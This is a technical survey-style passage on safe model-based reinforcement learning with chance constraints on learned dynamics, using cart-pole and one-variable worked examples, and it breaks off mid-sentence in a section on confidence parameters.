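# Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Chance Constraints on Learned Dynamics

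## The control problem and the unknown residual

Safe model-based reinforcement learning methods control a physical system, such as a drone or a robot arm, when the engineer has only an approximate model of how it moves. A program learns the missing part of the model from its own trials. While it learns, it must also keep the probability of breaking a safety rule, such as a height limit for the drone, within a bound the user chooses.

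The methods draw on control theory, which proves how a controller will behave under a given model of the system, and reinforcement learning, which works from data and can handle systems that lack a good model, but usually without any proof. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) surveys both fields and states their common problem in terms of a system model, a cost function and constraints, any of which may be partly unknown. This section considers the case where the engineer knows the cost and the constraints but only part of the model.

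### States, actions and episodes

The *state* x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. In the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, the state has four entries: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *action* u, which control engineers call the input, is what the program chooses, here the horizontal force on the cart. At each time step k = 0, 1, 2, ..., a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every state, determines u(k), and the system moves to x(k+1). Each step also yields a *reward*, a number that scores how well the task is going (control theory uses a cost, which is the reward with its sign reversed). An *episode* is one trial of a fixed number of steps, after which the system returns to a starting state. The learner changes its policy over successive episodes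 to increase the total reward.

A model-free learner adjusts the policy, or an estimate of future reward, directly from the rewards it has received. A model-based learner first fits a model that predicts x(k+1) from x(k) and u(k), then uses the model to choose actions. Model-based learning tends to need fewer trials, but the more important difference for safety is that the program can predict where an action would lead and reject it before taking it. Without a model or some other prior knowledge, the program finds out that a force is too large only by applying it. However, if the model is wrong, the program may reject the wrong actions.

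### The residual

Most physical systems are neither fully known nor fully unknown. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, write this as

x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), u(k)) + d(x(k), u(k)) + ε(k).

The *nominal model* f̂ is the part the engineer has before learning begins, usually derived from the laws of mechanics. The *residual* d is the difference between the true dynamics and the nominal model. It may come from imprecise parameters, such as a guessed mass, or from environmental effects that the equations leave out. The last term, ε, is *process noise*, the randomness that remains no matter how much data the learner collects.

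The dynamics can always be split this way, as Brunke and colleagues point out, because d is defined as whatever f̂ leaves over. (In their notation, which reverses the one above, a bar marks the nominal part and a hat the unknown part.) The equation is therefore useful only when the engineer assumes something about d, for example that it is small or that it changes slowly from one state to the next. Every safety guarantee in this field rests on an assumption of that kind.

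Learning only d, rather than the whole of the dynamics, leaves less for the data to explain and gives the learner a better default prediction in places it has not visited. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, learned the dynamics of several systems without a nominal model. Their method fits a Gaussian process to the change in state from one step to the next. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every input, and theirs assumes a mean change of zero before any data arrive. Far from the data, the mean predicted change therefore approaches zero, which is a poor guess for a falling pole. If the learner instead fits d and assumes a mean of zero for it, the prediction far from the data approaches f̂, which is ordinary mechanics.

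Older methods of dealing with d involve less learning. Robust control assumes a fixed bound on d and designs one controller that works for everything within it. Brunke and colleagues describe the result as usually conservative and poorly performing, since the controller must handle disturbances that may never occur. Adaptive control adjusts unknown parameters online, but it requires knowing the form of the equations. Learning d from data does not require a formula for the error, and the bound can shrink where there is evidence.

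The data come almost for free. After each step the learner knows the state it was in, the action it took and the state it reached, so it can subtract the nominal prediction:

x(k+1) − f̂(x(k), u(k)) = d(x(k), u(k)) + ε(k).

Each transition gives one noisy observation of the residual at one state and action. An episode of 200 steps gives 200 such observations, all along the path the system took. Zhou and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that the noise is hard to remove explicitly in practice, so their model in effect learns d plus ε. Before the first episode, they safely collect a small data set, because without prior information about d, the initial guess at its size could violate the assumption that d is bounded.

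### What a residual looks like on a cart-pole

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, create a residual on purpose, by giving the learner the right equations with the wrong numbers in them. The simulated cart has mass 1.0, the pole has mass 0.1, and the length parameter is 0.5. In the nominal model the cart has mass 1.5, the pole 0.05, and the length is 0.4. With m_c and m_p for the two masses, l for the length, G for gravity, p for the cart's position and θ for the pole's angle, the equations are

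M = (u + m_p l θ̇² sin θ) / (m_c + m_p)

θ̈ = (G sin θ − M cos θ) / (l (4/3 − m_p cos² θ / (m_c + m_p)))

p̈ = M − m_p l θ̈ cos θ / (m_c + m_p).

An angle of zero is upright in these equations, although the paper's text at one point gives the upright goal as 180°. Putting both sets of numbers into them, with gravity at 9.8, shows how far the nominal model is off:

| Situation | True value | Nominal value | Difference |
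|---|---|---|---|
| Cart acceleration, pole upright and at rest, force of 5 | 4.88 | 3.31 | 1.57 |
| Angular acceleration of the pole, same situation | −7.32 | −6.20 | −1.12 |
| Angular acceleration of the pole, tilted by 0.1 radians, at rest, no force | 1.57 | 1.88 | −0.31 |

The nominal cart is too heavy, so the nominal model underestimates by about a third how much a push accelerates it. The nominal pole is too short, so it falls too fast. d is the accumulated effect of these acceleration errors over one time step. If the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, the acceleration error of 1.57 becomes an error of about 0.03 in the cart's predicted velocity after one step. The process noise in this simulation has a standard deviation of 0.001, roughly thirty times smaller, so ignorance about the system threatens safety far more than the noise does.

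The first row also shows that the error depends on the action. With the pole upright and at rest, the error is 1.57 for a force of 5, −1.57 for a force of −5, and zero for no force. A residual model that takes only the state as input must predict the same error in all three cases, so it cannot match them all. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to several earlier methods, which learn d as a function of the state alone. Their model has the form d(x, u) = f̃(x) + g̃(x)u, with one part that depends only on the state and another that multiplies the action. Dynamics of this form are called *control-affine* and are common in robotics; manipulators and quadrotors also have them.

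The cart-pole is a fairly easy test of learning because its whole residual comes from three wrong numbers in a formula the engineer already has, and adaptive control might well find them. The quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in the same paper is somewhat harder. Its nominal model uses a mass of 0.8 instead of 1.0 and omits the wind, which the simulation represents as the sine of the drone's position. No choice of mass can reproduce that wind. Because the wind depends only on position, it belongs to d and the learner can discover it, whereas random gusts would belong to ε.

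### Epistemic uncertainty and process noise

The distinction between uncertainty about the residual and process noise matters throughout this subject. The first is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Process noise is a form of *aleatoric uncertainty*, which does not shrink. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions that both have the possible answers "head" and "tail": how a coin will land, and what the Swahili word *kichwa* means. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can remove only the uncertainty about the word, by looking it up in a dictionary.

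The source of uncertainty matters a great deal when a program can act on that uncertainty, though it may matter little when the program only makes predictions. If the model is uncertain at some state because it lacks data, the learner can avoid that state or gather data nearby until the uncertainty is gone. More data does not reduce process noise, so the controller must always keep some distance from unsafe states.

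The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one holds fixed. Adding a new measurement to the description of each case can make apparent randomness predictable. For example, gusts are noise to a drone without a wind sensor, but adding one lets the drone learn part of the disturbance as a function of the measured wind.

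*Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares the vocabulary of physicists and machine learning researchers, finds that the machine learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" in a narrower sense, to mean uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. But a model can have little parameter uncertainty and still be the wrong kind of model, as with the state-only residual above, and more data of the same sort will not fix that. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count uncertainty about both the parameters and the kind of model as epistemic. This wider meaning is better for safety, though the uncertainty it covers is harder to quantify.

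### The safe set and the chance constraint

A safety rule divides the states into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The usual way to write it is with a function c that is zero or positive on acceptable states and negative elsewhere. The *safe set* is then the set of all x with c(x) ≥ 0. For their cart-pole Zhou and colleagues use

c(x) = 1 − p²/2.5² − ṗ²/3.0²,

where ṗ is the velocity of the cart. A cart at rest may stand anywhere within 2.5 of the centre, while at position 2 its speed may not exceed 1.8. Including the velocity makes sense, since a fast cart near the end of the track may be unable to stop. The angle of the pole does not appear in the formula at all, so the pole can fall over without violating anything. Keeping it up is a matter for the reward.

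Brunke and colleagues distinguish three strengths of safety rule. A hard constraint demands c(x) ≥ 0 at every step without exception. A soft constraint only encourages it, for example through a penalty, or through a limit on the expected total cost of violations over an episode. Between them is the *chance constraint*:

Pr(c(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α.

The user chooses the *failure probability* α, the upper limit on the probability that the system violates the rule. The 2026 paper sets α to 0.02 for the cart-pole and the quadrotor. One argument for accepting a chance constraint is that a hard constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If the noise follows a bell curve, arbitrarily large disturbances have some small probability, and no controller can guard against them all. The formula doesn't specify which randomness the probability refers to or what period it covers, and closely related papers differ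 on this. The 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues attributes the uncertainty to both d and ε, whereas the 2026 paper motivates the constraint by epistemic uncertainty about d.

### Origins

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) introduced chance constraints in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, which studied how to schedule heating oil production when demand depends on the weather. Charnes and Cooper (1959) turned the approach into a general method of planning under uncertainty in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), Charnes, Cooper and two colleagues recall that their first model was a game against nature. It produced plans suited to an opponent with foresight and ill will, which seemed a poor description of the weather. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had failed to do so several times, so the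 researchers wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

The learning side has a separate history. Deisenroth and Rasmussen developed PILCO in 2011 to address model bias, the error that comes from planning as though the learned model were correct. PILCO carries the uncertainty of the Gaussian process through the plan, an idea they trace to work by Schneider in 1997. On a real cart-pole, it learned to swing the pole up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience. When they kept only the mean prediction, learning failed on a simulated version of the task. However, PILCO began by applying random forces, and it minimised expected cost with no safety constraint. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) later listed safe exploration among five practical problems of accident risk. Its example is a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping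 strategies but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The paper acknowledges a sizable body of earlier work on safe exploration.

### An example with one state variable

A system with a single state variable has all the same parts and allows calculation by hand. Let x be the position of a cart on a track, and let the action u be the distance the controller tells it to move:

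x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(x(k)) + ε(k).

The nominal model is x + u, in which the cart moves exactly the commanded distance. The residual d(x) is a push that depends on where the cart is, perhaps because the track slopes a little. The noise ε is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. There is a wall at x = 1, so c(x) = 1 − x.

Suppose the cart is at 0.5, the command is 0.2, and the cart arrives at 0.73. The nominal model predicted 0.70, so the observed residual is 0.03. The true d(0.5) could be 0.03 with no noise, or 0.01 with a noise of 0.02, and one trial is not enough to determine which. Averaging 25 trials from the same spot gives an estimate of d(0.5) with a standard error of 0.02/√25 = 0.004, but the noise in the next move from 0.5 will still have a standard deviation of 0.02.

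Now let α be 0.02 for a single step. A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.05 standard deviations with probability 0.02, so even a controller that knew d perfectly would have to aim no further than 1 − 2.05 × 0.02, or about 0.959. Learning more about d cannot reduce this *safety margin* of 0.041, because it comes from process noise. If the controller knows only that d(0.9) lies between −0.05 and 0.05, it must also allow for a push of 0.05 towards the wall, and the largest forward command that meets the constraint from x = 0.9 is 0.009. The 25 trials at 0.5 can narrow the range for d(0.9) only if d changes slowly between 0.5 and 0.9, and they provide no evidence of whether it does because they were all run from the same position.

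## How a learned model reduces trials on the real system

A physical system produces data only by moving, and every movement takes time, wears the hardware and may break the safety rule. A learned model lets a program do most of its practice in simulation. The program trains the model on real transitions, then uses it to generate as many simulated transitions as computing time allows.

In the 2026 cart-pole experiment, Zhou and colleagues use a planner that simulates 500 candidate sequences of forces before each push on the cart. Each sequence is 50 steps long, so the planner simulates 25,000 transitions for every real one. The simulated cart can run off the end of its track without damaging a real cart.

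A learned model reduces real trials because finding a good policy usually takes many more transitions than fitting the dynamics, and the model can simulate the extra ones. These simulated transitions add no new information about the system, since the model that generates them is fitted to the real data. A real transition also remains useful for fitting the model after the policy changes. Many model-free algorithms, by contrast, need fresh data after each policy change because they estimate the current policy's performance from trials of that policy.

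Sutton's Dyna (1991) trains an ordinary model-free algorithm on interactions simulated by a learned model. In 2011, PILCO showed that learning with a Gaussian process model could require very few real trials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, which replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a set of separately trained neural networks whose disagreement indicates a lack of data. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which trains a model-free learner on simulated trajectories that start from states the real system has visited. The trajectories are short, so model errors have few steps in which to build up.

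*SafeDojo* (2026) extends the idea to robots that act on camera images. It uses a video predictor as the model, so the policy can improve without real trials that might damage something. The predictor learns from clean recordings but must later predict from its own imperfect frames. Training occasionally freezes the input video to make the predictor more tolerant of these frames.

### Fewer trials, less exposure

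Under a safety constraint, running fewer real trials reduces the risk of failure during training as well as the cost. Suppose that each episode has a failure probability of exactly 0.02 and that failures in different episodes are independent. Over 200 episodes, the expected number of failures is four, and the chance of at least one is 98%. If a model cuts training to 10 episodes without changing the risk per episode, the expected number falls to 0.2 and the chance of at least one failure to 18%.

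This calculation probably makes the model-based learner look better than it is. The learner still has to run the first episodes on the real system, when its model has the least data and makes its worst predictions.

### The measurements of Zanger and colleagues

Theorems bound how many trials some model-based methods need, but the size of their advantage over model-free learning has to be measured. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) measures it on three simulated tasks, using the simulator in place of the real system. In AntSafe, a four-legged robot earns reward for speed and must keep its distance from walls that it can knock over. In HalfCheetahSafe, a two-dimensional runner must not get too close to a moving object ahead of it. AntCircle rewards the four-legged robot for running in a circle without leaving a corridor.

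CMBPO updates the policy with constrained policy optimization (CPO) but draws most of its data from a learned ensemble model. The experiments compared it with CPO trained only on real data and with two other model-free algorithms, PPO-L and TRPO-L, which penalize unsafe behavior and adjust the penalty's weight during training. In the reported experiments, CMBPO matched the performance of the model-free algorithms with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and satisfied the constraints about as well.

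The table gives the total safety cost, in thousands, that each method had accumulated by the time it produced a policy that met the constraint and reached a given average return.

| Method | AntSafe (return of 2500) | HalfCheetahSafe (return of 3000) | AntCircle (return of 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMBPO | 18 | 58 | 107 |
| CPO | 527 | 100 | 2395 |
| PPO-L | 422 | 515 | 1548 |
| TRPO-L | 385 | 223 | 1576 |

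Compared with the best model-free method on each task, CMBPO reduced the total cost by a factor of about 21 on AntSafe and 14 on AntCircle, but by less than 2 on HalfCheetahSafe. During training, it met the constraint slightly less consistently than the safe baselines, which Zanger and colleagues attribute to poorer estimates early on. The lower totals therefore come from shorter training rather than from safer behaviour at each step.

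There are several reasons not to assume that the factor of 10 to 20 applies to other problems. The experiment used four random seeds for CMBPO and only two for each baseline. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, a separate set of benchmark tasks, CMBPO performed poorly. The experiment also constrained expected total cost, as in a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), so the results are weak evidence about the probability that any one trajectory is unsafe.

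All three baselines discard old data as the policy changes, but some model-free algorithms reuse it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested CPO alongside one of these, soft actor-critic, and CPO took far longer to converge on both tasks. The comparison is imperfect because soft actor-critic had no explicit safety constraint, only episodes that ended at a violation. It still suggests that part of the advantage Zanger and colleagues measured may come from reusing data, which does not require a model.

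### A comparison from 2026

Zhou and colleagues (2026) give sample efficiency as a reason for using a model, and their learner converges on the cart-pole task in about 10 episodes. They ran this test without their uncertainty-aware safety constraint. They compared the learner only with another model-based learner and with a planner that has the true dynamics, so the test does not show how many episodes the task would need without a model.

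*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) compares both kinds of learner on two simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In the first, a cart-pole must travel almost to the end of its track without dropping the pole or leaving the track. In the second, called Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions must walk without falling or jumping too high. The paper's method, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model and uses it to train a safety filter, which changes an action only when the action cannot be shown to be safe. The filter then screens the policy's actions on the real system (here again a simulator).

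Dyna-SAuR had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than PPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method, and than a model-free method that learns its own filter. On the cart-pole, it failed at most once per run and had the highest return of the safe methods. On Walker, its return matched that of PPO-Lagrangian. Infoprop-Dyna, a model-based learner without any safety mechanism, had higher returns than all of them but also failed at least a hundred times more often than Dyna-SAuR. The safety therefore came from using the model to train a filter, not from the model alone.

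The failure counts exclude the initial data collection. Before safe learning began, Eisele and colleagues collected 30,000 transitions on the cart-pole and 4,000,000 on Walker, with no safety constraint. They used a stabilising controller with added noise and replaced every second action with a random one. To keep the comparison fair, they gave the model-free methods the same number of interactions before counting their failures. Each round of Dyna-SAuR collects only 40,000 further transitions, so the initial data for Walker equal a hundred rounds. The experiment shows that a model can make learning much safer once enough data exist, but it doesn't show how to collect those data safely.

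Eisele and colleagues defend the initial data set by arguing that safety without any prior knowledge is an ill-defined problem. Logged data from any other controller could replace it. Dyna-SAuR does not use a nominal model, which is another form of prior knowledge. With one, the learner would only have to learn the residual between the nominal model and the real dynamics, and might need far fewer initial transitions, but their experiments do not test this.

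### Model exploitation

Even when a model is accurate on average, its errors can lead a program that optimises against it to choose badly. The one-variable example, in which a cart has a wall at position 1, shows how this happens.

Suppose the controller compares 100 plans, each of which would take the cart to 1.02, just past the wall at 1. The model's prediction for each plan has a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The average size of the error is 0.008, so the model would seem fairly accurate if tested on randomly chosen plans. A plan looks safe only if the model predicts a position of 1 or less, which means the prediction must be at least two standard deviations too low. The probability of this is 0.023 for each plan.

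But the controller checks all 100 plans and keeps those that look safe. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one unsafe plan passes is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Any unsafe plan that passes has an error of at least 0.02, two and a half times the average. If moving further along the track earns more reward, the controller will choose such a plan over a safe one. This is called *model exploitation*, because the search selects actions that look better than they are due to the model's errors.

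Similar plans have similar errors, so 100 plans give fewer than 100 independent chances to find an error. But training a policy on a model for thousands of updates searches much more widely than this controller does. A more powerful optimiser makes the problem worse because it is better at finding the errors.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, when the system carries out a misjudged plan, the outcome is worse than predicted and the new data help correct the model at that point. Under a safety constraint, that outcome may itself be a violation. A safety guarantee therefore needs an error bound that holds at whichever action the optimiser picks, which a low average error does not provide.

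Zanger and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for expected cost. It limits how far the true change in cost, when one policy replaces another, can exceed the change that the model predicts. The allowance for error is

4Dε / (1 − γ), where ε = ε_π ε_m + (γ / (1 − γ)) (ε_π² + 2 ε_π ε_m).

Here ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies at any state, and ε_m is the largest difference between the model and the true dynamics. Both are measured as distances between probability distributions, and ε here denotes error, not process noise. D is the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost estimates, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight.

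With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.01, even a perfect model requires an allowance of about 4D because the policy has changed. A model error of one per cent (ε_m = 0.01) triples the allowance to about 12D, and the learner must leave that much room below the cost limit.

Zanger and colleagues consider the maximum errors intractable to compute and the resulting penalty possibly prohibitive. CMBPO therefore uses average errors over simulated states instead, and estimates them from how much the networks in its ensemble disagree. When average disagreement is high, it mixes more real data into the training set. It also ends each simulated trajectory once the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit. Both measures helped in the experiments, though the benefit of ending trajectories early was clearer. Neither restores the bound, because an average can be small while a few errors are large, and the networks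 can agree on a wrong prediction.

Dyna-SAuR deals with exploitation more directly. During training, the filter receives the same penalty for entering a region where the model is uncertain as for a failure, so it gains nothing by steering into such a region. Eisele and colleagues then checked the model's accuracy in the region classified as certain. They tested 32 actions at each state on two 81-by-81 grids of cart-pole states, for five successive models. Every tested state-action pair in the certain region had a one-step error below 0.01. Checking the worst-case error is the right kind of test, but the two grids cover only thin slices of the four-dimensional state space.

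Another remedy is to judge safety by the least favourable prediction that fits the data. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an earlier method that computes optimistic bounds for the reward and pessimistic bounds for the constraints. A model error that makes an action look better than it is can still waste a trial, but it is less likely to make an unsafe action look safe.

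### Training without a learned model

If an accurate simulator already exists, there may be little reason to learn a model. A model-free algorithm can fail in the simulator any number of times, and the engineer can transfer the finished policy to the real system. But a simulator built from the nominal model alone is inaccurate because it treats the residual as zero, so a policy trained in it would not correctly account for how the real cart responds to a push.

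The other alternative is to train a model-free learner on the real system behind a safety filter. This is attractive for complicated systems because model-based barrier methods, as *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* points out, rely heavily on accurate models that are hard to design. Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce performance in the long run, though engineers have often assumed that it must.

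Their proof concerns a perfect filter, which leaves an action alone if it keeps the system inside the largest set of states where safety can be maintained forever, and otherwise replaces it with one that does. This filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones, so choosing the best action before filtering gives the same result as choosing the best safe action. An algorithm that converges to an optimal policy with the filter in place therefore earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

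The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts inside the safe set, and that the dynamics do not change. It also requires a failure probability of exactly zero, so it does not apply to Zhou and colleagues' simulated cart-pole, which has normally distributed noise.

Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot in two navigation tasks, with five random seeds each. A filter that simulated each proposed action and up to 100 steps of a fallback policy had no violations, and the learner using it matched or beat the unfiltered baselines. On one task, the learner also learned faster, probably because it spent no time on unsafe actions. A filter that relied on a learned safety score had some violations, but fewer than the baselines.

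The task learner was model-free, but the better filter needed a simulator to look ahead and relied on the fact that this robot is safe once it stops. Many systems cannot always stop safely. When Walker is in the air, for example, no action can undo a jump that was too high.

Training the fallback policy took two million steps, compared with 100,000 for one task and 150,000 for the other. Those steps are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to take them before it had a filter to protect it. Oh and colleagues note that one filter can serve any number of tasks, so this training is needed only once, provided that the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

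## What the failure probability refers to

The chance constraint as written so far doesn't specify the period it covers, which may be one time step, an episode or the whole of training. It also doesn't specify the source of randomness, which may be process noise, uncertainty about the residual, or the data the learner happened to collect. With α at 0.02, the chance that an episode contains a violation can be 2% if the constraint covers the whole episode and 98% if it covers each time step separately.

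### One step, one episode, all of training

Let an episode have T steps and let training have N episodes. A *per-step* constraint limits the probability of a violation at each step separately:

Pr(c(x(k)) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α, for every k from 1 to T.

A *joint* chance constraint requires all the steps of an episode to be safe together:

Pr(c(x(k)) ≥ 0 for every k from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − α.

A training-long constraint extends this to every episode. With x_n(k) for the state at step k of episode n, it is

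Pr(c(x_n(k)) ≥ 0 for every k from 1 to T and every n from 1 to N) ≥ 1 − α.

A controller that fails independently with probability 0.02 at each step satisfies a per-step constraint with α = 0.02, but it has a 98.2% chance of failing at least once in a 200-step episode. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) objects to per-step constraints for this reason, and adds that the problem is worse when the length of the task isn't known in advance.

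One reason per-step constraints remain popular in control is that, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe at every step of an infinite horizon is zero, so no controller could satisfy a joint constraint (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023, *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*). Even with a failure probability of 0.0001 per step, the chance of a failure reaches one half after about 6,900 steps, which is less than two and a half minutes at 0.02 seconds per step. For tasks with a definite end, Schmid and colleagues consider the joint constraint generally more meaningful.

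Guarantees about training are often weaker than the third formula. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) separates algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after learning has converged. Even a guarantee that covers training may apply to each policy along the way and not to the run as a whole. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a model-free method that estimates its safety constraint from a batch of episodes before each policy update. If the estimates for any one update are misleading with probability 0.0001, then all the policies in 1,000 updates meet the constraint, up to a tolerance, with probability at least 90%.

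But a policy that meets the constraint may still fail in 2% of its episodes. To estimate the failure probability to within 0.01, the theorem requires at least 200,000 episodes per update, of which about 4,000 would fail. Mestres and colleagues train in simulation, where a fall does no damage, and say their experiments use fewer episodes than the theorem requires.

### Boole's inequality and the safety margin

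Joint probabilities are hard to calculate because they require an integral over all the steps at once. Most methods avoid this with Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound:

Pr(violation at some step) ≤ Pr(violation at step 1) + ... + Pr(violation at step T).

The probability of failure over a 200-step episode is at most 2% if the probability at each step is at most 0.02/200 = 0.0001. This follows from the union bound, which holds regardless of how failures at different steps depend on each other. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) divides the total equally among steps in this way, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still relies on the same bound.

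This requires a larger safety margin. In the one-variable example, the cart's process noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the wall is at 1. The table gives the margin the cart needs when the residual is known exactly. The third column assumes normally distributed noise. The fourth uses the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which requires only a finite variance and gives a margin of √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations for a failure probability p.

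| The 2% limit applies to | Allowed per step | Margin, normal noise | Margin, any noise with this variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.14 |
| An episode of 200 steps | 0.0001 | 0.074 | 2.0 |
| Ten such episodes | 0.00001 | 0.085 | 6.3 |

With normal noise, a limit 200 times stricter less than doubles the margin, because the tails of the distribution fall off quickly. Without that assumption, the margin becomes longer than the track. The joint guarantee therefore adds little to the margin only if the noise is normal far out in its tails, where there are hardly any data to check it. Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, use the Cantelli–Chebyshev margin with a Gaussian process model, and acknowledge that it is known to be overly conservative. They divide α among the constraints but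 not among the time steps, then search for factors between 0 and 1 by which to shrink the margins.

### When failures cluster

If failures at different steps are independent, Boole's inequality only slightly overstates the probability that an episode fails. At 0.0001 per step, 200 steps give a failure probability of 1.98%, against a limit of 2%. The overstatement is much larger when failures cluster. Suppose that a cart which leaves the track always stays outside for 20 steps. The sum on the right-hand side then counts each excursion 20 times, so at 0.0001 per step only 0.1% of episodes fail. The per-step limit therefore imposes a much wider safety margin than the designer's 2% limit requires.

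In the extreme case where all 200 steps fail together or none does, a per-step failure probability of 0.02 gives a joint failure probability of 0.02. Without knowing how failures depend on each other, we can conclude from 2% per step only that between 2% and 100% of episodes fail. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) likewise attributes the conservatism of Boole's inequality to neglected correlations.

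Learned dynamics make clustering likely because the residual is the same function at every step, so a controller that underestimates the push near the wall does so on each visit. Lew and colleagues give the example of a payload whose unknown mass stays fixed for a whole episode, which correlates the errors along the trajectory. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) instead models the uncertainty as an independent draw at each step. Boole's inequality holds in both cases, but the bound it gives is reliable only if the per-step probabilities are right. Assuming independence can make them too low, because independent errors partly cancel over an episode while a constant error accumulates.

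### Risk allocation

Equal shares are rarely the best way to divide α. Any shares α₁, ..., α_T that sum to at most α are valid, and choosing them is called *risk allocation*. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the concept to Ono and Williams in 2008 and compares it to dividing a limited resource.

Suppose the cart spends 10 of its 200 steps close to the wall and the other 190 in the middle of the track. Dividing the total allowed failure probability of 0.02 equally gives each step 0.0001 and requires a margin of 0.074 everywhere. If each of the 10 steps near the wall gets 0.0019 instead, the margin there falls to 0.058. The remaining 0.001 of the total, spread over the other 190 steps, requires a margin of 0.088, but a cart in the middle of the track has that much room anyway.

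The controller does not know in advance which steps will be close to the wall, since that depends on the plan. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes Ono and Williams's iterative method, which starts from a plan that satisfies every individual limit. The method moves unused risk to the steps whose limits restrict the plan, then plans again. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compared this with equal shares on a problem with a total limit of 0.03. The iterative method brought the true risk very close to 0.03, while equal shares left it far below.

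Reallocation does not solve the problem of clustered failures, because the sum still counts one long excursion many times. *Distributionally Robust RRT with Risk Allocation* (2022) mentions some sharper bounds but leaves them to future work. One of these, Hunter's bound, subtracts the probabilities that certain pairs of failures occur together.

### What a joint constraint permits

A joint constraint leaves the controller free to do anything in the fraction α of episodes that are allowed to fail. Schmid and colleagues show that the best policy must depend on whether the current episode has been safe so far. After a violation, the episode already counts as a failure, so the policy can ignore the safety rule and minimise cost. When every safe action has a high cost, the best policy may choose actions that are likely to violate the rule. It can do this by picking at random, before the episode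 starts, between two fixed policies, one safer and one with a lower cost.

This satisfies the formula but is hardly what a user means by a tolerable risk. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) remove the incentive by minimising the expected cost of the safe trajectories only. They point out that it doesn't matter how much battery a quadcopter used before it crashed.

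### Noise, the posterior and the data

If the residual d and the policy are both fixed, the remaining randomness comes mainly from process noise, and the failure probability is the long-run fraction of episodes that would fail. A Gaussian process treats d itself as random, with a *posterior* distribution over the functions it could be, given the data. A failure probability may average over this posterior as well as over process noise.

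For example, suppose d is known exactly for one cart, and noise pushes it into the wall in 2% of episodes. A second cart has negligible noise, but the posterior gives a 2% probability to a slope that would push it into the wall every time. Both carts have a 2% chance of failing in a single episode and an expected two failures over 100 episodes with an unchanged controller. But the chance of at least one failure in those 100 episodes is 87% for the first cart and 2% for the second, because the second fails either in every episode or in none.

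The draw of the training data enters when one treats d as fixed but unknown. A bound on the model's error, computed from noisy observations, will be wrong for some unlucky data sets. The *confidence parameter* δ limits the probability of drawing one of them. The usual guarantee then has one probability inside another:

Pr over data [ Pr over noise (c(x(k)) ≥ 0 for every k) ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, in other words, the learner obtains a policy that fails with probability at most α. When the error bound is wrong the formula offers no protection at all, so a cautious user counts failure as certain in that case. The overall failure probability is then at most

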